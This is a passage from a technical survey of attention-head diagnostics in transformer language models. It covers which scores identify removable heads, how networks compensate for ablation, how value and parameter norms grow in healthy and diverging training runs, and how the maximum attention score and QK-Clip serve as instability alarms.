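| First-token attention | 0.077 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| Average output norm, normalized | 0.457 | 0.435 | 0.473 |

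The threshold for first-token attention varies by a factor of 3.4, while the threshold for output norm varies by less than 10%. First-token attention also flagged heads in different layers on different datasets. On MMLU, it flagged over 60% of the heads in layer 23, but on PIQA it flagged over half of those in layer 3. The heads flagged by output norm were distributed similarly across layers on all three datasets.

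Text length probably explains much of this. The MMLU prompts contain five worked examples and are about 3,000 tokens long, while the PIQA prompts contain no examples. If attention is uniform under the causal mask, the first token gets an average weight of 0.003 in a text of 3,000 tokens and 0.13 in a text of 30. A threshold of 0.077 would therefore flag a head with uniform attention on the 30-token text. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed this model longer and longer pieces of three web texts, first-token attention flagged fewer and fewer heads. The share flagged by output norm fluctuated at first and then settled.

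### Where value norms and first-token attention did better

Value norms alone did poorly on MMLU, where a value-norm score was best for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and allowed just 5.76% of its heads to be removed. On each of the other two datasets, a value-norm score was best for four of the 14 models. On PIQA, the first token's value norm allowed 28.66% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B to be removed, while first-token attention allowed none. A value norm can be misleading because it ignores where the attention goes. A head may have one very short value vector but rarely attend to that token.

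First-token attention was the best score on MMLU for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B, by at most 1.2 percentage points. It was also best for three models on PIQA and two on WinoGrande, but the models were not always the same. For example, it was useless on PIQA for Qwen2.5-14B.

The position of the sink accounts for some of the failures. In sample attention maps, the sink in Qwen2.5-7B tended to be the second token, and OLMo-2 had two sinks. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying sinks by their high attention and low value norm, and adding up the attention on all of them. This would correct for the sink's position, but it would still miss a head whose values cancel.

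*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for first-token attention. Sok and colleagues permanently removed the heads that attended most to the first token, except those in the first and last layers. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 64.9% to 64.3%. Methods that choose what to remove by the size of weights or activations did worse. The comparison didn't include the output norm, so it doesn't show that first-token attention is better than the output norm.

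### What multiple-choice questions miss

A multiple-choice average can miss large losses in a model's ability to write out solutions. In the same experiment, the pruned Qwen3-4B fell from 86.1% to 31.7% on school mathematics problems, which require a written solution. Gemma-3-12B, pruned at the same ratio, fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test generated text, and they warn that wrongly removing a single head can spoil everything the model writes afterward.

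*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after removing half of a model's individual weights rather than whole heads. The study used questions that the intact model could answer both freely and from a list. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but could no longer produce it freely.

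MMLU also depends heavily on a few heads that match an answer to its letter. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, cut the last 14 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers. The model still scored 66% on MMLU. Switching off either of those two heads reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, while the average on six other benchmarks stayed at 39%. A drop on MMLU may therefore mean that the model can no longer pick the right letter, and a stable score doesn't show that it has kept its knowledge.

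A head can also matter for something that the test doesn't measure. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, trained on/off switches for the heads of GPT-2-XL to find which ones it could do without when predicting Wikipedia text. Removing 729 of its 1,200 heads improved perplexity on that text from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82. But the pruned model could recite only 473 of the 5,540 training passages that the intact model could recite.

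The test chose heads anew for each question, so a head that was removable on one question may have been necessary on another. The 12.18% is therefore also not a count of permanently useless heads.

### Measuring the output before the projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the norm of each head's output before the output projection, which could lengthen a short vector or shorten a long one. They repeated the MMLU test on three models with the norm measured after the projection. On average, 8.29% of heads were removable, compared with 8.60% when the norm was measured before the projection. Measuring after the projection did better on one model and worse on two, so the choice seems to make little difference.

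### Compensation by other parts of the network

The thresholds show that many of the flagged heads still produced non-negligible output. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a threshold of 0.457 flags every head whose output is less than 45.7% of the layer's average. Yet removing 19.54% of the model's heads barely reduced its accuracy on MMLU. The removed outputs may have been irrelevant to the questions, or other heads may have carried the same information. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of OLMo-2's heads are almost unpredictable from one another at initialization and become increasingly predictable during training.

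Other parts of the network may also compensate for a removed head. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that disabling one attention layer often led a later one to compensate partly. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much single heads directly contributed to the model's score for the correct next token on ordinary text. They then measured how far that score fell when they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. They found such compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token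 to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation for a removed head to the final normalization layer. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and because the layer divides by this norm, it amplifies what remains. Zeroing a head, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did, can change the norm more than replacing the head's output does. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend against zeroing.

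Much of the rest may not be a response to damage. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the compensation in one GPT-2 Small experiment to two heads that normally lower the score of a word the model is about to predict. When the heads that promote the word are removed, these two have less to suppress. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize this explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from one or two important neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the signal. They conclude that these components already oppose the signal in the intact model and that removing the signal merely lifts that opposition.

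The output norm can correctly show that a head is active even when the removal test correctly shows that the model can do without it. This may happen when the head writes a long vector that a later component mostly cancels.

How much a model compensates also depends on its size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They removed enough heads to cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.5. Pythia-410M made up the whole loss, while in Pythia-12B about 0.38 of it remained. For this task, at least, removing heads would make them look more dispensable in a small model than in a large one.

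None of the twelve scores uses gradients, but the earlier gradient analysis suggests one that does. To a first approximation, setting a head's output to zero changes the loss by −uᵢ · oᵢ at each position, which is the negative of the mean compatibility b̄ᵢ. Unlike the output's length, this estimate shows whether the output lowers or raises the loss, but removing a whole head may be too large a change for it to be accurate.

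### Logging the scores during training

The average output norm would be easy to log. FlashAttention already returns the head's output, so an engineer only has to compute its norm at each position. Using the same texts at every checkpoint would also be best, since all the scores depend on the input.

Normalizing the scores within each layer causes new problems in a run that may fail. If all the outputs in a layer shrink by half, every normalized score stays the same. If one head's output grows enormously, the other heads appear to become inactive. In a layer of 32 heads with equal output norms, if one head's norm grew by a factor of 40, the normalized scores of the other 31 would fall from 1 to 0.45, below the MMLU threshold for OLMo-2. A training log therefore needs the raw norms as well.

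Early in training, a low score may only mean that a head hasn't yet developed its function. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks one head of a 160-million-parameter model across checkpoints. At step 2,000, the head gave less than 1% of its attention to the position it mainly attends to in the finished model. By step 3,000, it gave that position 85%.

The removal test would also need a different measure of harm early in training. A model that still guesses on MMLU scores about 25% whichever heads are removed, so all of them would look inactive. Loss on held-out text would be more informative.

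Fu and colleagues have come closest to logging such scores during training. They defined a head's activity as one minus its average attention to the first token, and measured how unevenly activity was spread over the heads in each layer. In models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, this imbalance rose early in training and then levelled off. The rise was gradual and uneven with standard attention. All these runs trained normally, so a growing number of apparently inactive heads does not by itself indicate failure.

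It may still indicate wasted capacity. When Fu and colleagues added a penalty for uneven activity to the loss, models with standard attention improved by an average of 0.8 to 1.4 points across ten benchmarks.

Changes during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, might be easier to interpret. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the distributions of all their scores hardly differed between base models and their fine-tuned versions. A large shift would therefore be unusual, though nobody has tested whether it would precede a failure.

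## Growing value norms: diverging runs compared with healthy ones

Agarwal and colleagues count exploding value norms as a sign of instability, alongside vanishing ones. In *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared a stable and a diverging run of a language model with 830 million parameters and 24 layers. The runs differed only in peak learning rate, which was 0.006 in the stable run and 0.008 in the diverging one. Both rates are at least 20 times the 0.0003 that they call normal for this model. They chose such high rates because this is an easy way to make a small model fail.

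They logged the lengths of the outputs of four matrix multiplications in each layer: the joint multiplication that produces the queries, keys and values, the output projection, and the two feed-forward multiplications. In the diverging run, the outputs of all but the first feed-forward multiplication grew to more than twice their length in the stable run. The joint multiplication's output was already more than twice as long at step 1,000.

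To see which growth mattered, Rybakov and colleagues trained the original model and nine modified versions at six learning rates from 0.006 to 0.08.

| Change to the model | Highest rate without divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.006 |
| Attention scores halved | 0.008 |
| Attention weights clipped | 0.008 |
| Weight matrices divided by their spectral norm, with a learned scale | 0.02 |
| Learned scale on the output of each block | 0.02 |
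| Attention scores capped | 0.04 |
| Queries and keys normalized | 0.04 |
| Queries, keys, output projection and second feed-forward output normalized | 0.04 |
| Queries and keys normalized, scores capped | 0.06 |
| Queries, keys and values normalized, input normalization removed | 0.06 |

The output projection and the feed-forward output both grew dramatically in the diverging run, but normalizing them made no difference once the queries and keys were normalized. Their growth was therefore probably a consequence of the divergence. Rybakov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is growth in the queries and keys, which produces very large attention scores.

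The version with normalized values tolerated a learning rate 1.5 times higher than the version with only normalized queries and keys. But it also lacked the usual normalization of the head's input, so normalizing the values may not explain the difference. Capping the scores allowed the same increase without changing the values. At the normal learning rate, normalizing the values as well did not improve perplexity, which was 10.85, compared with 10.84 for normalized queries and keys alone and 11.19 for the original model.

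### Separating the values from the queries and keys

The joint layer outputs one vector containing every query, key and value at a position, so the vector's norm doesn't show which part grew. If the three parts each have a norm of 1, the whole vector has a norm of √3, or about 1.73. If the query and key norms then grow to 2.5 while the value norm stays at 1, the norm of the whole vector more than doubles to √13.5, or about 3.67.

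In *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, Qi, He and colleagues (2025) tracked the value matrix separately. They made a 12-layer vision transformer crash by omitting warmup, the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training. They logged 15 quantities, including the spectral norms of the value matrix, the output matrix and the product of the two. As the loss diverged, the spectral norm of the query-key product shot up to about 200,000. They list that product among the quantities that clearly differ between failed and successful runs, together with the normalization parameters, activations and gradients. They do not list the value matrix or its product with the output matrix. The comparison is loose because their successful example was a larger model trained with warmup.

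Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that the size of values can matter in *HybridNorm*. They trained language models with 550 million parameters on 400 billion tokens and varied which parts of attention they normalized. None of the models in this comparison normalized the attention layer's input.

| Normalized parts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Diverged |
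| Keys and values | 20.11 |
| Keys and attention output | 20.34 |
| Queries, keys and attention output | 20.00 |
| Queries, keys and values | 20.00 |
| All four | 20.05 |

Every version that trained successfully limited the size of either the values or the output they produce, and the one that limited neither diverged. With the usual normalization of the layer's input, Zhuo and colleagues reached a perplexity of 20.22 by normalizing only the queries and keys, and a slightly better 19.97 by normalizing the values too. Input normalization already limits how long a value can get, which may be why Rybakov and colleagues saw no clear benefit from limiting it again.

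Zhuo and colleagues also derive upper limits on the gradients. With ordinary input normalization, the limit for the query matrix is proportional to the product of the sizes of the key, value and output matrices. A large value matrix can therefore allow larger updates to the queries, and larger queries can allow larger updates to the keys. Normalizing the values removes the value matrix from this product. However, the actual gradients may stay well below these limits, and the study doesn't report value norms for the run that diverged. No published experiment seems to have tracked value norms through a failing language-model run.

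### Norms that grow while training goes well

Parameter norms also rise in healthy runs. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints from the successful training of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The total parameter norm grew almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and norms grew faster in later layers. At that rate, the total norm doubles whenever the number of steps quadruples. If the value matrix followed the same trend and its inputs kept a constant length, the value vectors would also double in length, even in a healthy run.

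*OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, gives separate norms for the query, key and value matrices over 400 billion training tokens. The query and key matrices stopped growing between 120 and 180 billion tokens. The value matrices kept growing until the end, though at a slowing rate, and grew most in the later layers. The loss on held-out text fell at every checkpoint, from 6.59 to 2.58.

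Unlike the harmless rise described above, another rise in the same project's attention layer resulted from a programming error. During an earlier attempt, a low-precision version of the attention calculation returned zero gradients for the queries. The learned scale of the query-key normalization grew steadily to compensate, and the gradient norm began to rise slowly at around 116 billion tokens.

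The earlier formula for the growth of a single value vector has a counterpart for a head's whole value matrix, W_V. Multiplying each entry of W_V by its own gradient and adding up the products gives Σᵢ uᵢ · oᵢ, which is the sum of the queries' mean compatibilities. One small step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the squared norm of the matrix by about

Δ‖W_V‖² ≈ −2η Σᵢ b̄ᵢ

The value matrix of a helpful head therefore grows, as single helpful values do, until making the output longer no longer helps.

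Random variation between batches adds to this growth. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a random walk in which noisy steps carry the weights away from zero while weight decay pulls them back. The two effects balance at a norm proportional to √(η/λ), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Quadrupling the weight decay would halve that norm, whether or not smaller weights fit the data better. The rule also gives a rough check on the divergence experiment. Raising the learning rate from 0.006 to 0.008 should increase the norm by only about 15%, so a shift in this balance can't explain the doubling that Rybakov and colleagues saw.

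Velikanov and colleagues also trained models of several widths and found that the outputs of their attention and feed-forward layers kept growing late in training, while the scores for the next token levelled off. They attribute the difference to normalization. Each layer normalizes what it reads from the residual stream, so the predictions don't change if everything written to the stream grows by the same factor. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this. It proves that when each layer normalizes its input, the best solution to a simplified training problem can have arbitrarily large vectors, and that weight decay limits their size.

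Growth that leaves the predictions unchanged can still make a run fail. Velikanov and colleagues attached learned scale factors to the weight matrices, at first without weight decay. The factors drifted, activations became very large, and some runs diverged or produced non-finite numbers. Adding a weak decay to the scale factors stopped the drift.

An alarm threshold would have to allow for normal growth over the whole run, because checking norms only at the beginning would miss later failures. In the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, 48% of the loss spikes occurred after the first 40% of training.

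### Spectral Alignment: direction instead of size

Qiu and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't depend on magnitudes. Every weight matrix has an input direction that it stretches most. Their statistic, Spectral Alignment, is the cosine of the angle between an input vector and that direction. It is 1 or −1 when the two are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Qiu and colleagues calculate the statistic for each input in a batch. In a healthy layer, some values are positive and others negative. It is a warning when nearly all of them come to have the same sign. Either sign counts, because the most-stretched direction can equally well point either way. For a simplified network without attention or normalization, they argue that strong alignment makes each training step increase the matrix's spectral norm, which in turn makes activations and gradients grow.

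They tested the statistic on two deliberately unstable runs, each with a stable run for comparison. One used a 12-layer GPT-2 model with low-precision FlashAttention. The other used Qwen2.5-0.5B at five times the learning rate of its stable counterpart.

| | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix examined | Keys, layer 2 | Feed-forward gate, layer 10 |
| Average alignment reaches about −0.2 | Step 6,671 | Step 76 |
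| Loss explodes | About step 11,000 | About step 647 |
| Lead time | About 4,300 steps | About 570 steps |

In both stable runs, the average stayed near zero. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so an average of −0.2 is a large shift.

The size-based statistics were less consistent. In the GPT-2 run, the spectral norm of the layer's attention weights became visibly abnormal around step 8,000, after the shift in alignment but about 3,000 steps before the explosion. The abnormality was visible only in comparison with the stable run. The spectral norm of the gradients fell from 0.08 to 0.01 as the GPT-2 failure developed, but it stayed near 0.01 in both Qwen2.5-0.5B runs. The largest activation differed early between the two GPT-2 runs, but it was similar in the two Qwen runs until just before the explosion.

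Qiu and colleagues also reject stable rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix stretches different directions. It was about 9 in both GPT-2 runs, and in the failing Qwen run it stayed near 400 until just before the end. *MSign* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. In one failing transformer, the average stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, as the gradient norm began to explode. This links stable rank to failure, but if the two changes coincide, stable rank gives little earlier warning than the gradient norm.

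The evidence for Spectral Alignment as an alarm is also incomplete. Qiu and colleagues used abnormal spectral norms to find the unstable layer, then looked at the alignment there. An engineer who doesn't yet know that a run will fail would have to watch every matrix, and they report no false-alarm rate for doing so. They studied two failures and didn't examine the value matrix in either.

### Ten times the norm, the same model

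Even a matching healthy run doesn't give value norms a fixed meaning. Suppose an engineer multiplies one head's value matrix by 10 and divides that head's part of the output projection, W_O, by 10. The two changes cancel:

(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · 10vⱼ)(W_O/10) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ W_O

Every value norm in the head is now ten times larger, but the head still adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream, so the model makes the same predictions. The queries, keys, attention weights and column sums are also unchanged.

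Compatibilities also stay the same. The head's output before the projection is ten times longer, and a given change in it now has a tenth of the effect on the loss. The upstream gradient is therefore uᵢ/10, and its dot product with the new value is (uᵢ/10) · (10vⱼ) = uᵢ · vⱼ. In the earlier example, an upstream gradient of (0, −1) and a value of (0, 1) had a compatibility of −1. These vectors become (0, −0.1) and (0, 10), and their dot product is still −1.

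The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that any invertible matrix, not just a number, can transform a head's values if the output projection undoes the transformation. This can change the relative lengths of two values. For example, dividing the first entry of the values (3, 0) and (0, 1) by 3 makes them equally long, and multiplying the first row of the output projection by 3 compensates for the change. The ratio between a sink's value norm and the average of the other positions is therefore not completely fixed either, although a value of exactly zero stays zero under any such transformation.

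*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tests a related ambiguity. Multiplying a head's query matrix by a number and dividing its key matrix by the same number leaves the attention scores unchanged but changes the sizes of the gradients. Kim rescaled the heads of a text classifier this way, then removed 22 heads from both the original and the rescaled model according to their gradient norms. The two models made identical predictions before the removal, but afterward one had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. The sets of removed heads differed in only four places. Ranking heads by raw value norm has the same weakness, because rescaling each head's values, and its output projection to compensate, can produce any order.

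A factor of ten is an extreme example. In eight publicly available models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Such small imbalances may explain why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got almost the same results whether they measured head outputs before or after the projection.

### What stops the values from drifting

The rescaled model makes the same predictions but learns differently. Its value matrix is ten times larger and gets a gradient ten times smaller, so under plain gradient descent the matrix changes 100 times more slowly relative to its size, while the output projection changes 100 times faster. Adam largely ignores the size of the gradient, so with Adam both factors are roughly 10.

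Plain gradient descent doesn't correct the imbalance. The squared norms of the head's value matrix and output projection follow the same growth formula, so with very small steps they change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant.

Weight decay restores the balance, though indirectly in the common optimizer AdamW. At each step, the decay shrinks the value matrix and the output projection by the same percentage, which alone would leave their ratio unchanged. But Adam's steps are small compared with the oversized value matrix, so the decay outweighs them and the matrix shrinks. In the undersized output projection, the steps outweigh the decay and the matrix grows. Both return toward the norm at which noise and decay balance. Velikanov and colleagues think this is why standard models rarely drift along such symmetries. This balance also means that healthy runs with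 different learning rates or decay strengths can have different value norms.

Rounding also breaks the symmetry. *OPEN-1B* stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart near 0.02 and about 0.001 apart near 0.2. A training step of 0.0003 would therefore change a weight of 0.02, but a weight of 0.2 would round back to its old value. If the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, as in the runs by Rybakov and colleagues, small steps can accumulate.

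Normalizing the values fixes their length, apart from any learned scale. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 then has no effect on the values, so dividing the output projection by 10 would change the model. If the normalization has a learned scale, however, multiplying that scale by 10 and dividing the output projection by 10 leaves the model unchanged. The value norm also stops being useful as an alarm, since it hardly changes whatever happens to the head.

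### Norms that allow a fairer comparison

The safest replacement is the length of vⱼW_O, the vector that a value would add to the residual stream if it received all the attention. Neither the factor of ten nor any invertible matrix changes this length, because the output projection cancels the transformation. The length does grow if everything written to the residual stream grows by a common factor, as in the late growth that Velikanov and colleagues describe. Dividing it by the length of the residual stream, or by the average for all heads in the layer, removes that factor.

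The next table compares the options for a layer of 32 heads with equal norms, in a model where every layer normalizes its input.

| Statistic | One head's values × 10, its projection ÷ 10 | Everything written to the stream × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Column sum | Same | Same |
| Compatibility | Same | Same |
| Value norm | × 10 | Same |
| Value norm ÷ layer average | × 7.8 | Same |
| Norm after projection | Same | × 10 |
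| Norm after projection ÷ layer average | Same | Same |
| Norm after projection ÷ length of stream | Same | Same |

Dividing the raw value norm by the layer average helps only if all the heads in the layer have changed by the same factor. A correction that takes less compute follows Kim's suggestion to balance each head's W_V and W_O before measuring. Multiplying the value norm by √(‖W_O‖/‖W_V‖) gives the norm the value would have if the two matrices had equal norms. This cancels the effect of multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by it, but not the effect of multiplying one by a general invertible matrix and the other by its inverse.

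To compute the norm after projection, the software can multiply W_O by its own transpose once per checkpoint and use the resulting small matrix for every value, since ‖vⱼW_O‖² = vⱼ(W_OW_Oᵀ)vⱼᵀ. With the dimensions of *OPEN-1B* (128 entries per value and 2,048 in the residual stream), this takes about a sixteenth as many multiplications per value as projecting each one directly.

None of these corrected norms has a track record as an alarm. Like the layer-normalized head scores, the ratios hide growth common to all heads, so an engineer still needs to log the length of the residual stream.

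## The largest attention score as an alarm, and its thresholds

In practice, the per-head number that engineers watch most is the largest attention score over all the queries and keys in a batch. The four diagnostics that Agarwal and colleagues proposed don't include attention scores. Once one position has nearly all of a query's attention, statistics based on attention weights, such as column sums and entropy, can hardly change, but the largest score can still grow from 20 to 20,000.

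### What large scores do to attention and its gradients

Softmax depends on the gaps between scores. If one position in a sequence of 8,192 scores 9 higher than all the others, which are tied, it gets about half the attention. A lead of 13.6 gives it 99%. Beyond a lead of about 104, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other weights to zero, and the score gradient, which was already tiny in the earlier example of the stuck query, becomes exactly zero.

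Large scores can also make attention erratic. If a training step makes one key 1% longer, a score of 10 changes by 0.1, but a score of 4,000 changes by 40. When two positions have similar scores of that size, a step like this can switch nearly all the attention from one to the other.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated how large the scores of an untrained head must be for attention to concentrate. If the tokens' vectors are unrelated, the critical standard deviation of the scores is √(2 ln T) for a sequence of length T, or about 4.2 for 8,192 tokens. Above this value, each query attends mainly to a few positions, however long the sequence is. The random initial weights alone determine these positions, and in their experiments, models initialized in this state failed to train.

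At the critical point, the largest of 8,192 random scores would be only about 18. The alarm thresholds in use range from 30 to 10,000, so attention can concentrate long before an alarm goes off. But sharp attention alone does not indicate a problem in a trained head.

The maximum score has an advantage over value norms and gradient norms, because the rescalings of paired matrices described earlier don't change it. But adding the same number to all of a query's scores raises the maximum without changing any attention weight. For example, if every score in a row is 4,000, the attention is uniform. Monitoring the gap between a query's largest score and its average score would avoid this problem.

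### From a large vision model to small language models

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that Dehghani and colleagues saw attention scores grow while training a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and solved the problem by normalizing queries and keys. Zhai and colleagues called the resulting concentration of attention "attention entropy collapse".

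Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates when trained without QK normalization, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it trained successfully at a rate of 0.3, a thousand times the lowest rate they tested.

They traced the growing scores to longer queries and keys rather than to queries and keys pointing in more similar directions. A score is a product of the two, so if both double in length, the score quadruples. *QUEST* (2026) reports the same link between scores and norms in vision transformers. Softmax saturation can't be the whole cause, because Wortsman and colleagues saw the same instability in a variant of attention without softmax.

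They also used the maximum score to predict a failure before the run began. For models of several sizes, they recorded the score in the first layer at step 2,000. All the runs with scores above 10,000 diverged. They then fitted a curve to the scores at each learning rate, which predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged with a score close to the predicted one. This method takes a series of smaller runs, but it lets an engineer change the settings before starting the large one. Scores recorded much before step 2,000 were uninformative.

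A high learning rate could cause both the large scores and the divergence. To test whether large scores do harm by themselves, Wortsman and colleagues forced the maximum score in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss got worse at around 1,000. By 10,000, it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers at all.

The same study reports a failure that this alarm probably would not detect. Late in training, the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities can drift to very negative values. This happened in models with normalized queries and keys, and an extra penalty on the prediction scores fixed it.

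### Low entropy in healthy and failing runs

Zhai and colleagues linked low attention entropy to unstable training. To counter this, they divided weight matrices by their spectral norms and multiplied the result by a learned scale. In the comparison by Rybakov and colleagues described earlier, a similar change helped, but less than QK normalization.

Entropy is a poor alarm by itself because it can also fall to nearly zero in a healthy run. Qi and colleagues call this collapse benign when each position attends almost entirely to itself. In malignant collapse, which accompanied their training crashes, the attention map is also sparse but has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few patterns.

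Column sums can help tell apart attention patterns that both have zero entropy. If each of 1,000 positions attends only to itself, every column sum is 1. If all of them attend to the same position, its column sum is 1,000 and the rest are zero. However, a strong attention sink in a healthy language model produces nearly the same map as the second case, so neither low rank nor a lopsided set of column sums proves that a run is failing.

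Qi and colleagues also examine the weights that produce the attention map. They multiply the query and key matrices and calculate what share of the sum of the product's squared singular values comes from the largest few. In a crashed model, fewer than ten singular values accounted for nearly all of the sum, while in a successful model it was spread over all of them.

In the failed run, the spectral norm of this product rose gradually before the loss diverged. In the successful run, the norm rose to a moderate level and then fluctuated around that level. The learned parameters of the normalization layer before attention changed smoothly in the successful run but rose sharply in the failed one. These differences help explain the failure, but the jump in the norm described earlier came too late to be much of a warning, and the gradual rise before it also occurs in healthy training.

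### QK-Clip

The developers of the Chinese language model Kimi K2 (2025) turned the maximum score into an automatic correction called QK-Clip. Anson and Aitchison (2025) give the algorithm in *Controlling changes to attention logits*. After each optimizer step, the software does the following for every head:

1. It reads the largest attention score, *S*, that the head has produced since the previous step.
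2. It compares *S* with a threshold, τ, and calculates γ = min(1, τ/*S*).
3. It multiplies the head's query matrix and key matrix by √γ each.

If *S* is below the threshold, γ is 1 and nothing changes. If the threshold is 100 and a head's largest score is 160, γ is 0.625 and both matrices shrink to 79% of their size. The largest score on the same input would then be 100.

The correction shrinks all the head's other scores by the same factor, including those that were never too large, so one extreme score makes the whole head less selective. A position that led another by 10 now leads by 6.25, so it gets about 520 times as much attention instead of 22,000 times.

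The third step differs in models with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design that saves memory during text generation by storing one short vector per token instead of full keys. All heads share the part of each key that encodes the token's position, so shrinking that part for one head would shrink it for all of them. QK-Clip therefore leaves the shared part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the head's query matrix by the full γ.

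MLA is also the reason to clip rather than normalize, because normalizing a key seems to require the full key, which MLA avoids storing. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *QK-Normed MLA* that storing one extra number per token for each group of heads is enough to normalize keys without storing them in full. In their benchmark, this slowed text generation by less than 2%.

Clipping is less disruptive than stopping a run, because a false alarm only shrinks two matrices. Clipping also repeats whenever the score crosses the threshold again. QK-Guard, which *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) tests on low-precision failures, instead turns on QK normalization permanently after the first alarm.

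### How well clipping works

Anson and Aitchison compared clipping with other methods in language models of about 1 billion parameters. They used the two thresholds from the Kimi K2 work, 30 and 100, and trained each model for 5,000 steps at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03. At the lowest rate, all methods performed about equally well. At the middle rate, clipping did worse than QK normalization, especially with MLA. At the highest rate, clipping didn't prevent instability.

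Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in MLA models with 400 million parameters. At an ordinary learning rate, the model trained using QK-Clip with a threshold of 100 completed 100 billion tokens, but its loss was higher throughout than with QK normalization. It averaged 44.75% on eight tasks, compared with 46.33% for the normalized model. At a learning rate ten times higher, the clipped model's maximum attention score grew rapidly despite the clipping, and training failed at step 884 with undefined gradients. The normalized model continued to learn at that rate.

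A likely reason is that clipping acts only after a step has produced a large score. If the next step is large enough to undo the correction, the head's scores exceed the threshold again before the next clip. Normalization, by contrast, limits the scores within every forward pass.

Clipping also makes the maximum score less useful for monitoring. In the 100-billion-token run, the score fluctuated near 100 because clipping kept bringing it back to that level. A head corrected slightly once and a head corrected at every step can have the same logged maximum. The factor γ and the number of corrections per head would distinguish them.

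Results in other kinds of model are more favourable. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a vision model for self-driving cars that had loss spikes without clipping and none with it. The threshold was 1,000, ten times the higher of Kimi K2's two thresholds. Clipping also made the model more accurate in 16-bit arithmetic. The clipped model's 16-bit outputs differed from its 32-bit outputs by 0.004 on average, compared with 0.032 for a version with QK normalization, whose largest attention score was 5,125.

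### Different thresholds for different causes

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether one threshold works for failures with different causes. They trained two groups of language models with 540 million parameters. One group trained on clean text at learning rates between 0.0325 and 0.0525. The other trained at a rate of 0.0185 on text in which 30 to 70% of the tokens were random insertions from a set of only five tokens. Real web text contains similar noise, such as long strings of random digits and letters. They chose the ranges of learning rates and noise levels so that about the same share of runs would fail in each group.

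Zhang and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. They compared the maximum attention scores at step 1,000, when the earliest divergence occurred.

At high learning rates, some runs diverged in every setting where the maximum attention score exceeded about 4,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800, and scores stayed below 4,000 even when 70% of the tokens were noise and all 20 runs diverged. Both thresholds held for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and for a model that routes tokens to specialized sub-networks.

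An alarm set at 4,000 would therefore have missed every failure from noisy data. An alarm set at 1,800 would have caught them, but it would also have flagged any clean-data run with a score between 1,800 and 4,000, and no clean-data run diverged in that range. If a run does diverge in that range, noisy data is the more likely cause. Parameter norms provide a second check, because they grew with the learning rate but not with the amount of noise.

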